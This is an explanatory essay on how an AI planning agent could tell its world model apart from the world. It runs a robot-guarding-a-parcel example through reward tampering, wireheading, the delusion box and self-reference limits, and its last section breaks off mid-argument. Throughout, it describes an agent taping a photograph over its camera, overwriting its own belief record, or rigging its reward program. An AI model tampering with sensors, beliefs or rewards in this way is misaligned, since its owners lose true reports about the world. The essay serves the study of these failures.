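# How an AI Agent Could Treat Its World Model as a Model: Building and Checking the Map-Territory Distinction

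## What it means for a machine to confuse its model with the world

The map-territory distinction is the difference between a representation (the map) and the part of the world it represents (the territory). A road map, a weather forecast, a photograph and a belief are all maps in this sense. An AI system that plans its actions also uses a map. It tries out possible actions in a model of its surroundings, then carries out the one with the best predicted result. Such a system confuses map and territory when it treats the model, a prediction or a sensor reading as if it were the thing itself, or when its designers give it a goal based on the same mistake.

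### Korzybski's maps and Jaynes's fallacy

The phrase "the map is not the territory" goes back to Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who founded general semantics, a school of thought about language. The essay *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* transcribes his two main statements of the idea, from a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931 and from his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). In his example, Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east, and a map that shows them in the order Dresden, Paris, Warsaw will send a traveller the wrong way. "A map is not the territory it represents", Korzybski wrote, but a correct one "has a similar structure to the territory", and he thought this similarity explains why maps are useful.

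The half about structure is now mostly forgotten. The essay traces this to S. I. Hayakawa, an English professor whose popular 1939 version kept the warning, added that no map represents all of a territory, and left out the requirement of similar structure. That requirement matters at least as much as the warning for a robot, which has to act and needs a map to do so. The important questions are whether the relations in its map also hold in the room and what the robot does when they don't.

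Korzybski also remarked that an ideally correct map would have to include a map of itself, and a map of that map, without end. He took this from the philosopher Josiah Royce, who in 1899 imagined a perfect map of England laid out on English ground, which would have to show itself because it would be part of England. The essay objects that no real map does this and that the remark fits badly with the rest of Korzybski's account. That is fair for maps of countries, but Royce's picture suits a robot rather well, because a robot's model sits in a memory chip inside the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a study of agents that are part of their own environment, points out that such an agent is smaller than its environment and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Its map is therefore certain to contain some error or omission. The map is also a physical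 object in that environment, so the agent's own actions may be able to alter it.

In *Probability Theory as Logic*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1990) describes two forms of a related error, which he named the mind projection fallacy. People either mistake a product of their own imagination for a real property of nature, or take their own ignorance as a sign that nature itself is undetermined. He mainly objected to speaking of "random" processes as though randomness were a property like mass. He noted that one could write a hundred completely deterministic computer programs whose output has the same long-run frequencies as "random" events. An observer without the program would have almost no chance of finding the rule from the data, but would be wrong to conclude that there is none.

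Jaynes backs this with a calculation. Suppose that a counter clicks at a known average rate, and let $n_1$ be the number of clicks up to time $t_1$ and $n_2$ the number up to a later time $t_2$. Anyone who forecasts the clicks still to come needs the rate, and $n_1$ adds nothing to it. Anyone who already has $n_2$ and wants to estimate $n_1$ finds that the rate drops out altogether:

$$p(n_1 \mid n_2) = \binom{n_2}{n_1}\left(\frac{t_1}{t_2}\right)^{n_1}\left(1-\frac{t_1}{t_2}\right)^{n_2-n_1}$$

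With ten clicks in an hour, the best guess for the first half-hour is five, whatever the rate. The later total did not cause the earlier clicks, and yet it is the best evidence about them. A probability, on this view, expresses what someone can infer from the information at hand, and need not correspond to any physical influence. (Jaynes pressed the same charge against the standard reading of quantum theory, where many physicists would part company with him. Nothing about robots turns on that.)

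The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Mind projection fallacy* uses Korzybski's terms to describe the fallacy as confusing statements about one's map with statements about the territory. If a robot's model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a parcel being on the table, that number describes the robot's information about the parcel, which is either on the table or somewhere else. Looking changes the probability without moving the parcel.

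### The parts of an agent that plans

The idea that acting well requires an inner model is older than AI. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads and can use it to try out alternatives before acting. Edward Tolman showed in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

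An AI planning agent has four parts. Its observations are the data from its sensors, such as camera images. Its world model predicts what will happen, including the results of each action it could take. Its planner uses the world model to search for actions whose predicted results score well, and its goal determines the scores.

Much of what a goal concerns never appears in the observations, so engineers give the world model latent variables, which the model infers rather than observes directly. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (2025) gives the example of an environment whose floor has fewer colours than positions. An agent that sees only the colour beneath it cannot tell from one glance where it is. At each time step $t$, its model needs an observation $O_t$ (the colour) and a hidden variable $H_t$ (standing in for the position),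 which it infers from the sequence of observations so far. The paper evaluates such a model by its expected surprise, roughly how improbable the observations were under the model. This measure is sensible but incomplete, because a camera pointed at an unchanging picture produces hardly any surprise, however wrong the model may be about everything behind the picture.

Stored observations do not replace latent variables. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) describes agents, for instance in the video game Minecraft, that can retrieve video frames of places they have visited but cannot find their way back. These agents have never built a representation in which the places have positions.

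*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes the causal model that governs the world, $\mathcal{M}$, from the agent's internal model, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$. The agent picks the decision with the highest utility under $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, but $\mathcal{M}$ determines the results. According to the paper, there is no reason in principle to expect the two models to match. An agent may therefore plan faultlessly and still fail. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that navigate a grid. An agent that misses its target square may still have acted sensibly, given its mistaken beliefs about the grid.

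### The parcel and the camera

Suppose that a robot has the task of keeping a parcel safe in a room, and that it sees the room only through a camera. In its memory it keeps a record of where the parcel is, and its planner consults this record. Three courses of action are open to it:

- It can guard the parcel, by staying near it and stopping anyone who tries to carry it off.
- It can tape a photograph of the parcel over the camera lens.
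- It can overwrite its record, so that the entry reads "in the room" from then on.

In terms of the four parts, the parcel's position is a latent variable, the camera image is an observation, and the record is the world model's current estimate of the position. Guarding acts on the position, taping acts on the image, and overwriting acts on the estimate.

On an ordinary day the parcel's position, the camera image and the robot's record agree, because the position determines the image and the image updates the record. A designer who watches the robot only on such days cannot tell which of the three it works to preserve, so the fault is easy to build in and hard to notice. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn to maximise a numerical reward. It separates the intended reward, which encourages the task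 the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. For the robot, the intended reward depends on the parcel. If the designer computes the observed reward from camera images, the robot can earn it with a photograph.

### Five confusions

The example is simple enough to separate five errors that people often run together under the one slogan.

1. Changing the sensor instead of the world. The robot tapes up the photograph, and every later image shows a parcel whether or not one is there. Everitt and colleagues class this as tampering with the information that the reward function has about the environment; the extreme case is the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

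2. Changing the belief instead of the world. The robot edits its record, and the parcel is no safer than before. Alignment Forum's *The Map Is Not The Territory* illustrates this with a ball on a field, which a kick will send to the other side and a belief will not.

3. Trusting a plan that works only in the model. Say the robot's model treats every closed door as a locked one. The planner will find that the robot can shut the door and go off to recharge, which scores well in the model and may lose the parcel in the room. A planner that searches widely for high scores tends to land on errors like this one, a tendency known as model exploitation.

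4. Taking its own output for evidence. At noon the robot writes in its log that the parcel will still be on the table at one o'clock. At one it reads the entry back as though it were a sighting, and its confidence rises without a new look at the table.

5. Mistaking a simulation for the real environment, or the reverse. Engineers can rehearse a robot in a simulated room, where a lost parcel costs nothing. A robot that takes the real room for a rehearsal may try something reckless, and one that takes a rehearsal for the real room may call actual police about a parcel that does not exist.

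The word "confusion" fits some of these cases only loosely. A robot that trusts the closed door or its own log has a false belief, but the robot that tapes up the photograph may have an accurate model of the tape, the lens and the unguarded parcel. If its goal is for the image to show a parcel, taping up the photograph correctly solves the problem its designer set. The confusion is then in the goal, so a more accurate model would not fix it and could well make it worse, because the robot would be better at finding solutions like the tape.

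The robot also doesn't need to understand cameras. Everitt and colleagues don't assume that an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit its reward process, and they cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". A robot that once knocked a picture in front of its lens by accident and received a high reward could learn to repeat the movement without any concept of a lens.

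### Having a map and knowing that it is a map

An agent can have an excellent model of the world without representing that it is a model. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* by contrasting mice with people. A mouse can see, but it does not know that it has a visual cortex, so it cannot correct for an optical illusion. A person can look at a bizarre image and work out that part of it comes from the eye, which requires what Yudkowsky calls "distinct mental buckets for the map and the territory". He cites no experiments on mice, but the distinction does not depend on his being right about them.

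A chess program is a cleaner case, because its map of the game is about as good as a map can be. It holds the exact position and rules, and it can work out with certainty what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. Suppose a human operator moves the pieces on a wooden board, and the operator's sleeve pushes a bishop one square to the side. The program goes on finding strong moves for a position that is no longer on the board. It has no variable for whether its record matches the board, so it has not wrongly concluded that they match. This does no harm in a match between two programs, where the record is the game, but it can mislead the robot in the room, because its parcel can move without the record changing.

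The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made much the same complaint about computers in general. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes his example of a user who tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the file goes onto the wrong one. A person might make the same mistake, but Smith objects that the computer cannot distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that happens to fit it. The robot has the same problem if a thief takes the parcel and leaves an identical box on the table. It has to keep the parcel safe, but the description "the brown box in the picture" also fits the replacement.

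Smith asked for much more than this. Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, recalls his view that a genuinely intelligent system must distinguish appearance from reality, care about the difference, and take itself to be a knower. He called what existing AI does "reckoning" and reserved "judgment" for systems that meet the full standard. Mitchell, an AI researcher, agrees that nothing built so far meets it. Whether a machine could care about anything is a hard question, but an engineer can leave it open and work on the narrower requirement of telling appearance from reality. A robot could have separate variables for the image, the parcel and how far to trust the link between them, without anything mattering to it. Smith would presumably still call this reckoning, but the robot could register a taped-over lens as a fault.

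Researchers still dispute whether language models, the systems behind chatbots and many software agents, have a world model at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Yann LeCun and colleagues think models that generate text one piece at a time lack a world model in principle. However, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to extract a map of a grid from GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to navigate that grid. The probes could use activity from before the model began its written reasoning. This is decent evidence that the model had a map of the grid, but it doesn't show whether the model represented that map as something that could be wrong.

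*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating language-model agents, divides an agent's world model into seven components. One is a self-model, which covers what the agent can do, where its knowledge stops and how uncertain it is. The paper rates this component as fragmentary in current agents, where it finds confidence about single steps.

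## What the agent has to represent

A self-model can be as simple as a confidence score attached to each step of a plan. The robot with the parcel needs more than this, because a score of 0.9 doesn't distinguish a slightly blurred image from a photograph taped over the lens. For the robot to treat its model as a model, the model must include five things, listed here roughly in the order an engineer would add them.

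| What the model contains | What the robot can then represent |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the world | The parcel is probably on the table but may be gone |
| A variable for the record, separate from the variable for the fact | The record reads "in the room", and the parcel is gone |
| A causal account of how observations produce the record | The record reads "in the room" because of a photograph |
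| The record as a physical object | Writing to this memory chip changes the record and leaves the parcel where it is |
| The possibility that every hypothesis is false | Something has happened to the parcel that the model has no entry for |

### Uncertainty about the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks would ask why the robot needs a model at all. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) describes his tradition, in which engineers build robots that rely on the physics and geometry of the situation instead of internal representations. On this view, the world is its own best model. The idea has some appeal here, since a robot that keeps one gripper on the parcel needs no record of the parcel's location and so has none to overwrite.

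Once the robot turns round to see who is at the door, it needs some internal state that represents the parcel's position. To choose between guarding the parcel and chasing a visitor, it also has to predict what each would lead to. A robot that keeps no record and steers directly by the camera image can still be fooled by the photograph, because it has nothing to compare the image with.

So the robot's stored position can be wrong, and the simplest way to allow for that is to store probabilities, say 0.9 for "in the room" and 0.1 for "gone", which give it a reason to look again. Some of its uncertainty may have nothing to do with what it has seen. It might know the couriers' timetable and that couriers take any box without a label, but not have worked out that one of them will take this parcel at noon. *Embedded Agency* calls this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences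 of one's own beliefs. Standard probability theory can't represent it because the theory assumes a reasoner who already knows all those consequences, which no finite machine does.

Probabilities alone don't give an agent a map-territory distinction, though. The robot's 0.9 is a probability about the parcel, and its model doesn't yet represent that probability itself.

### The record and the fact

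Let $X$ be the parcel's actual position and $R$ the entry in the robot's record. Each can be "in the room" or "gone", which gives four combinations. A robot with a variable only for $X$ can't represent the two combinations in which the record doesn't match the parcel's position. Adding a variable for $R$ gives it a second-order representation, which is a representation of another representation.

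The robot can now learn how far to trust its record. If past checks found the parcel in 96 of the 100 cases where the entry read "in the room", then

$$P(X=\text{in the room} \mid R=\text{in the room}) = 0.96$$

If the designer fixes this number at 1, the variable is there but does nothing.

However, once the robot has learned that an entry deserves only 0.96, it should act on 0.96, and that number becomes its opinion. The separate variable is therefore most useful for a part of the robot, such as its vision software, or for an earlier state, such as the log entry from noon. If the robot tries to assess all of its current opinions at once in this way, it runs into self-reference, which has firm mathematical limits.

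*Embedded Agency* describes a proposed structure of this kind, in which the agent separately represents what it knows about itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure this structure is right, and remark that babies surely don't learn that way. That objection seems weaker for a robot, since engineers can choose its architecture.

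Some critics object that the map-territory distinction assumes, without argument, the correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a belief is true if it matches reality. They argue that people only ever have experience, so they must assume that a territory exists before they can compare a map with it. These critics would prefer to call a belief true to the extent that it predicts experience.

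An engineer can accept much of this. The robot can treat the parcel, $X$, as a hypothesis rather than a metaphysical assumption, because models that include a parcel predict better than models that include only images. But if "experience" means the robot's camera images, the proposed substitute fails in the case that matters, when the robot has taped up the photograph. Its predictions about the camera images then always come true, even if someone has taken the parcel. The critic can correctly reply that a belief about a parcel also predicts what would happen if somebody lifted the box. But the standard then covers observations that the robot may never make, including its owner's, and the model needs something to connect them, which $X$ does under either theory of truth.

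### How the record came about

The record $R$ depends on the camera image $I$, which depends in turn on the parcel's position $X$ and on the state of the lens, $L$. An engineer can draw this with arrows from causes to effects:

$$X \rightarrow I \leftarrow L, \qquad I \rightarrow R$$

Suppose that the robot begins with a probability of 0.9 that the parcel is in the room and 0.01 that a photograph covers the lens. Through a clear lens the image shows a parcel only if one is there, and with the photograph in place it always shows one. When the robot sees a parcel in the image, Bayes' rule gives

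$$P(\text{in the room} \mid \text{image shows a parcel}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.01} \approx 0.999$$

If the robot itself taped the photograph over the lens, it knows that the image would show a parcel whether or not one was there, so the probability stays at 0.9 however many images arrive. In the model, the tape has cut the arrow from $X$ to $I$. A robot that has learned only that parcels and images of parcels occur together has no arrow to cut, and it will still arrive at 0.999. *Embedded Agency* gives another example of the same mistake, a person who carries an umbrella to try to make it rain.

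The calculation assumes that whether someone covers the lens is independent of whether the parcel is there. A thief who covers the lens after taking the parcel would violate that assumption. If thieves leave a photograph behind in half of the cases where the parcel is gone, the probability that the parcel is there, given the same image, is only $0.9/(0.9+0.1\times0.5)$, or about 0.95.

The lens variable $L$ also helps the robot discover tampering by others. A live image flickers, and the parcel's shadow moves across the table during the afternoon. An image that never changes is improbable if the lens is clear, but it is exactly what a photograph would produce. Including $L$ in the model lets the robot treat such an image as evidence against the camera, rather than as a run of successful predictions. A pressure plate under the parcel would reveal the tampering sooner, but the robot would still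 need $L$ to draw the right conclusion when the plate and camera disagree.

### The record as an object in the room

Like Royce's map of England, the record is part of the place it describes, because the chip that stores it is in the room. Theories of ideal agents often leave this out. *Embedded Agency* discusses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in. AIXI exchanges actions, observations and rewards with its environment but is otherwise separate from it, like a person playing a video game. A robot designed this way could predict that driving through a deep puddle would wet its wheels but fail to predict that the water would ruin its chip.

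With the chip in its model, the planner can predict that overwriting the chip would change $R$ to "in the room" and leave $X$ unchanged. The robot could use this knowledge to protect the chip or to edit it, depending on its goal. A better self-model therefore does not by itself prevent belief tampering, which is editing one's own beliefs for a reason other than accuracy.

Other people can also read the chip. *Embedded Agency* imagines a cartographer mapping a road that is still being built, while the builders look at each map and route the road to prove it wrong. Suppose a thief reads the robot's record over the network. He takes the parcel if the robot forecasts at least a 0.5 probability that it will still be in the room at one o'clock, and otherwise leaves it. He therefore takes the parcel if the forecast is 0.9 and leaves it if the forecast is 0.1, which makes either forecast more likely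 to be wrong.

Ramstead and colleagues doubt that a strict distinction between map and territory holds up when a map is also a piece of territory. They defend the free energy principle, a theory that describes any physical thing that persists as if it were inferring the causes of what acts on it. Critics accuse the theory's supporters of mistaking this description for a property of the things described. Ramstead and colleagues reply that the accusation is itself a fallacy. They say their theory is a map of those parts of the territory that behave like maps, so the scientist's map remains separate from the system's map. They add that a thing and its environment model each other across their shared boundary, and that map and territory are ultimately "dual perspectives".

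This weakens the distinction less than the paper's title suggests. Ramstead and colleagues accept that people sometimes do confuse map and territory, for example in hallucinations and delusions. They also restate the fallacy as a failure to distinguish the recognition model, which a thing's internal states encode, from the generative model, which gives the joint probabilities of causes and their consequences. The robot's separation of $R$ from $X$ serves much the same purpose.

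The principle is less useful for deciding whether a given robot distinguishes its model from the world, because the principle uses such a broad notion of a model. Anything coupled to another thing has a model of it, in what the paper itself calls a "very trivial sense". A robot therefore has a model whether or not it can work out that its lens is covered.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

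Suppose the robot's model allows the parcel to be on the table, on the shelf, on the floor or gone. Someone opens it, removes the contents and puts the empty box back on the table. None of the four hypotheses describes this. A robot that uses Bayes' rule will still divide all its belief among them, because their probabilities must add up to 1, and "on the table" will end up with nearly all of it.

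Realizability is the statistical term for the assumption that the truth has some probability from the start. *Embedded Agency* explains that even when this assumption fails, the robot's total loss in predicting its observations exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$, where $\pi(h)$ is the starting probability of $h$. With four equally likely hypotheses, the excess is at most two bits in total, over any length of time. The robot will therefore predict its camera images about as well as the best hypothesis it holds.

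This guarantee doesn't cover the parcel's contents. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent without realizability may have beliefs that swing back and forth forever, probabilities that don't match how often things happen, bad estimates of latent variables, and wrong beliefs about what causes what. The bad estimates of latent variables are the worst of these problems for the robot, because its goal depends on those variables.

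To detect when all its hypotheses are wrong, the robot can check how well the best one predicts in absolute terms, as well as how it compares with its rivals. It can't simply reserve some probability for "none of the above", because Bayes' rule needs every hypothesis to assign a probability to each possible observation, and "none of the above" assigns none. Suppose the full parcel weighs three kilograms and the empty box one, and the table has a pressure plate where the parcel stands. Each of the four hypotheses predicts a reading of either three kilograms or zero, but the plate reads one. The robot would pick the least bad hypothesis if it only made comparisons, but if it can also represent that all four have failed, it can stop and call its owner.

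### Limits on a model of oneself

According to *Embedded Agency*, the robot's model can't include a complete and accurate description of itself. A self-model with every detail of the agent would have to be as big as the agent, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head".

In practice the robot can manage with a coarse self-model. It needs to represent that a certain entry reads "in the room", that the entry came from the camera at noon, and that such entries are wrong about 4% of the time. It doesn't need a second copy of every bit in the chip, but without one it has no assurance that the details it left out don't matter.

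A second limit would apply even with unlimited memory. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. As *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states the theorem, there is no formula True in the language such that, for every sentence $\varphi$,

$$\mathbb{N} \models \text{True}(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) \iff \mathbb{N} \models \varphi$$

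Here $\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner$ is a number that serves as a code for the sentence $\varphi$, and $\mathbb{N} \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true of the natural numbers. With these codes, a sentence about numbers can also be about sentences. If the formula existed, we could use it to construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

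The same limit applies to some probability functions. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers functions that have to agree with the standard interpretation of arithmetic. Arithmetic can't define such a function for its whole language, because the definition would also yield a definition of truth for that language, which arithmetic can't provide.

These theorems still allow the robot to have a variable for "this entry is correct" that covers every entry about the parcel, the table and the door. Tarski's theorem only prevents the variable from covering every sentence the robot could formulate, including those about correctness itself. The traditional solution is a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate for the one below, and an engineer can stop after building two or three levels.

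### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found another way around this problem in 2013. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the result, says that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

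Let $P(\varphi)$ be the probability that the robot assigns to a sentence $\varphi$, and let $P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$ be the expression that the robot's own sentences use to refer to that probability. Ideally, the robot would follow the rule that $P(\varphi)$ lies between $a$ and $b$ exactly when the robot is certain that it does. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why this is impossible. Take a sentence $G$ equivalent to $P(\ulcorner G\urcorner) < 1$. Any value of $P(G)$ leads to a contradiction. If $P(G) < 1$, the rule makes the robot certain that $P(\ulcorner G\urcorner) < 1$, and therefore certain of $G$, so $P(G) = 1$. If $P(G) = 1$, the robot is certain that $P(\ulcorner G\urcorner) < 1$, and the rule then requires $P(G) < 1$.

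The four authors keep only one direction of the rule. Their reflection principle requires that, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

A slightly weaker statement in the other direction follows from it:

$$P\big(a \le P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \le b\big) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \le P(\varphi) \le b$$

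The difference between $<$ and $\le$ prevents the contradiction. The robot can know its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but it can't always know them exactly.

We can test the principle on the thief who reads the robot's record. Let $G$ be "the parcel is still in the room at one o'clock". Given the thief's habits, $G$ is true just when $P(\ulcorner G\urcorner) < 0.5$. If the robot's probability for $G$ were above 0.5, the robot would be certain of that, and therefore certain that the parcel would go, so the probability would be 0. If it were below 0.5, the robot would be certain that the parcel would stay, so the probability would be 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, where the principle allows the robot to be unsure which side of 0.5 it falls on. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* works through a similar sentence with a threshold of 30%, and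 finds a 30% chance that the probability is slightly under the threshold and a 70% chance that it is slightly over.

The beliefs are now consistent, but the parcel is no safer. A real robot stores its probability to a fixed number of digits, so a thief who can read those digits can follow his rule. The robot would probably do better to randomise its patrols than to refine its forecast, just as rock-paper-scissors players avoid being predictable by choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability.

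The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable $P$ exists, but it doesn't give a way to compute it. The robot also cannot be certain that it satisfies the principle in general. Each instance holds, but *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* reports that a contradiction follows if $P$ assigns probability 1 to the general statement. The robot cannot start with a little confidence in its own principle and build it up, either. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent $P$ that obeys the principle must assign probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a matching principle stated in its own language.

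Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, reach a related conclusion from different starting points. They begin with basic rules for probabilities that can apply to statements about probability, including the rule that anything provable has probability 1. They then add an axiom of introspection, which requires anyone certain of something to be certain of being certain:

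$$P(\varphi)=1 \;\rightarrow\; P\big(P(\varphi)=1\big)=1$$

The system becomes inconsistent if you add this axiom (if you are certain, then you are certain that you are certain) or the matching one for lack of certainty. Adding the converse of the first axiom (if you are certain that you are certain, then you are certain) causes no contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues note that the first pattern might still hold in some system that obeys the basic rules. Adopting it as an axiom causes the inconsistency, because the system can then prove the pattern about itself.

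This matters mainly when a robot has to vouch for its own reasoning as a whole, such as before it installs a new version of its software, and much less for its beliefs about parcels. The main obstacle is Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" can already prove $\varphi$. The system therefore can't establish in general that its own proofs can be trusted, and *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states that the 2013 result leaves this problem open. Engineers would therefore do well to keep some checks outside the robot.

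### Transparent and opaque representations

A robot could have all of the variables described so far and still make no use of them. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2005) calls a representation transparent when the system using it cannot recognise it as a representation, so that the system seems to itself to be in direct contact with the thing represented. He says this happens because introspection doesn't reach the earlier stages of brain processing that produced the representation. An opaque representation is one that its user can recognise as a representation. An ordinary dream is transparent to the sleeper, and it becomes at least partly opaque if she realises that she is dreaming.

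In Metzinger's theory, transparency is a property of conscious experience and one of the conditions for consciousness. A designer can use his point about access without the part about consciousness. Suppose that one robot's vision software passes its planner only the entry "parcel: on the table", while another's also passes along which camera the entry came from, the time, and when the robot last tested the lens. In this functional sense, the first entry is transparent to the planner and the second is opaque. A spreadsheet with a column for sources would also count as opaque, so opacity in this sense doesn't imply consciousness.

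The planner should be able to look up the history of an entry when it needs to, especially when two sensors disagree or when a plan would affect the camera or the memory chip. Opacity should not be required everywhere, because the note about the lens test is itself a representation and would need its own note, and so on. Metzinger also observes that a single coherent world model reduces the information a system has to process to select an action. A robot steering round a chair has no time to review how it came to believe the chair is there.

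The history must also affect what the robot does. Metzinger thinks that people represent their own relation to the things they perceive, as in "I am someone who is looking at the book in my hands". The robot's counterpart would be an entry such as "the camera has a clear view of the parcel". If that entry stays "true" whatever happens, the robot represents the relation but learns nothing from it. Similarly, a chatbot may write that its information could be out of date while nothing in its planning depends on the remark. Whether such remarks accurately describe its internal state has to be tested by experiment.

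### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith's objection to existing AI would still apply after all these improvements. A system that does what he calls reckoning handles its representations correctly by its own rules but doesn't treat the world as the standard for whether they are right. The robot might keep a flawless record, with sources, times and probabilities, that is still about the parcel only for the people who read it. For judgment, the system itself would have to treat the parcel as what determines whether the record is correct.

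An engineer can test some of this through the robot's behaviour. Someone carries the parcel out while the robot is charging, and the engineer observes whether the robot goes to look, and whether it then corrects the record or interferes with the evidence. Whether it looks depends on its goal. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to the parcel being in the room, looking takes 1 unit of effort, and discovering a theft early saves 100 units. If the robot's goal concerns the parcel, looking has an expected benefit of $0.05 \times 100 = 5$ units, which is more than the effort, so it should look. If its goal is for the record to read "in the room", looking has negative value, because the record already reads that way and looking could only lead to a change in it.

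A robot that passes this test may still not care about the parcel in Smith's sense, but its owner can rely on it to go and look.

A harder problem for the engineer is deciding what in the world the record should be checked against. The designers chose "parcel" as a category, and the robot uses that category when it checks the world. If a thief has emptied the box and left the contents under the table, looking more closely won't settle whether the parcel is in the room. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "ontological crisis" for the general case, in which the objects an agent values turn out to be missing from a better model of the world. This can happen whenever an agent replaces one model with another. With a parcel, at least, the robot can ask its owner whether the box or the contents mattered.

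## Giving the agent a goal about the world

Suppose the owner replies that she wants the whole parcel, box and contents, to stay in the room. The designer still has to turn this wish into a number that the planner can maximise. The number could be a reward signal, a score for the camera image, the robot's later confidence that the parcel is there, or the position that the robot's current model predicts for the parcel. This choice determines whether the robot guards the parcel.

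### Four candidates for the goal

Let $X=1$ if the parcel is in the room this evening and $X=0$ if it is gone. Let $I=1$ if this evening's camera image shows a parcel, and $I=0$ if it doesn't. Let $B$ be the probability that the robot's record will then give to the parcel being in the room, and let $r$ be the reward that the robot will receive. For an action $a$, the four possible goals are

$$
\begin{aligned}
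V_{\text{reward}}(a) &= \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid a\,] \\
V_{\text{image}}(a) &= P(I=1 \mid a) \\
V_{\text{belief}}(a) &= \mathbb{E}[\,B \mid a\,] \\
V_{\text{parcel}}(a) &= P(X=1 \mid a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The robot works out all four with the model it has now, before it acts. They differ only in what it is predicting. Say that the model makes these predictions for the robot's three actions:

| Action | Parcel in the room, $P(X=1)$ | Image shows a parcel, $P(I=1)$ | Expected later belief, $\mathbb{E}[B]$ |
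|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the parcel | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Overwrite the record | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

One robot tries to maximise the image, so it tapes up the photograph. Another tries to maximise its later belief, so it overwrites its record. Only the third robot guards the parcel, because its goal is about the parcel's predicted state. All three have the same model, and the robot that tapes up the photograph correctly predicts that it will probably lose the parcel.

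Taping the photograph doesn't raise the later belief above 0.3, because the robot remembers covering the lens. Guarding doesn't raise the average later belief above the predicted 0.9 either, because the robot will see a parcel and be certain of it in nine cases out of ten, and will see an empty table in the tenth. For any action that leaves the robot's memory and its way of updating intact, $\mathbb{E}[B \mid a] = P(X=1 \mid a)$. The belief goal and the parcel goal can therefore differ only on actions that interfere with memory or updating, which are belief tampering.

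Overwriting the record is the crudest way to do that. The robot could also tape the photograph over the lens and erase its memory of having done so. If it went back to assuming a 1% chance of a covered lens, the image would raise its belief from 0.3 to $0.3/(0.3+0.7\times0.01)$, or about 0.98.

The reward has no column because its value depends on how the reward is set up. If a program on a nearby computer gives reward whenever the image shows a parcel, the reward goal has the same scores as the image goal. If the robot can reach that computer, it can also fix the program's output at the maximum, which scores 1.0 whatever the camera shows.

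### The delusion box

Changing the signal in this way is called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. They ran wires into the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats send a current through them by pressing a bar. The rats neglected food to keep pressing. The delusion box is a theoretical counterpart to wireheading. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the analogy precise for agents that maximise a reward and looser for other agents, which have no reward signal to raise.

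Ring and Orseau introduced the box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They take an idealised agent modelled on AIXI and place a function $d$ between it and its surroundings. The surroundings produce an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives $o_t = d(o^e_t)$. At first $d$ changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it at every step as part of its action. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box.

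The reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward contained in its latest observation, sets $d$ to report the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box existing and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and doing without it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, so the agent switches no later than when

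$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

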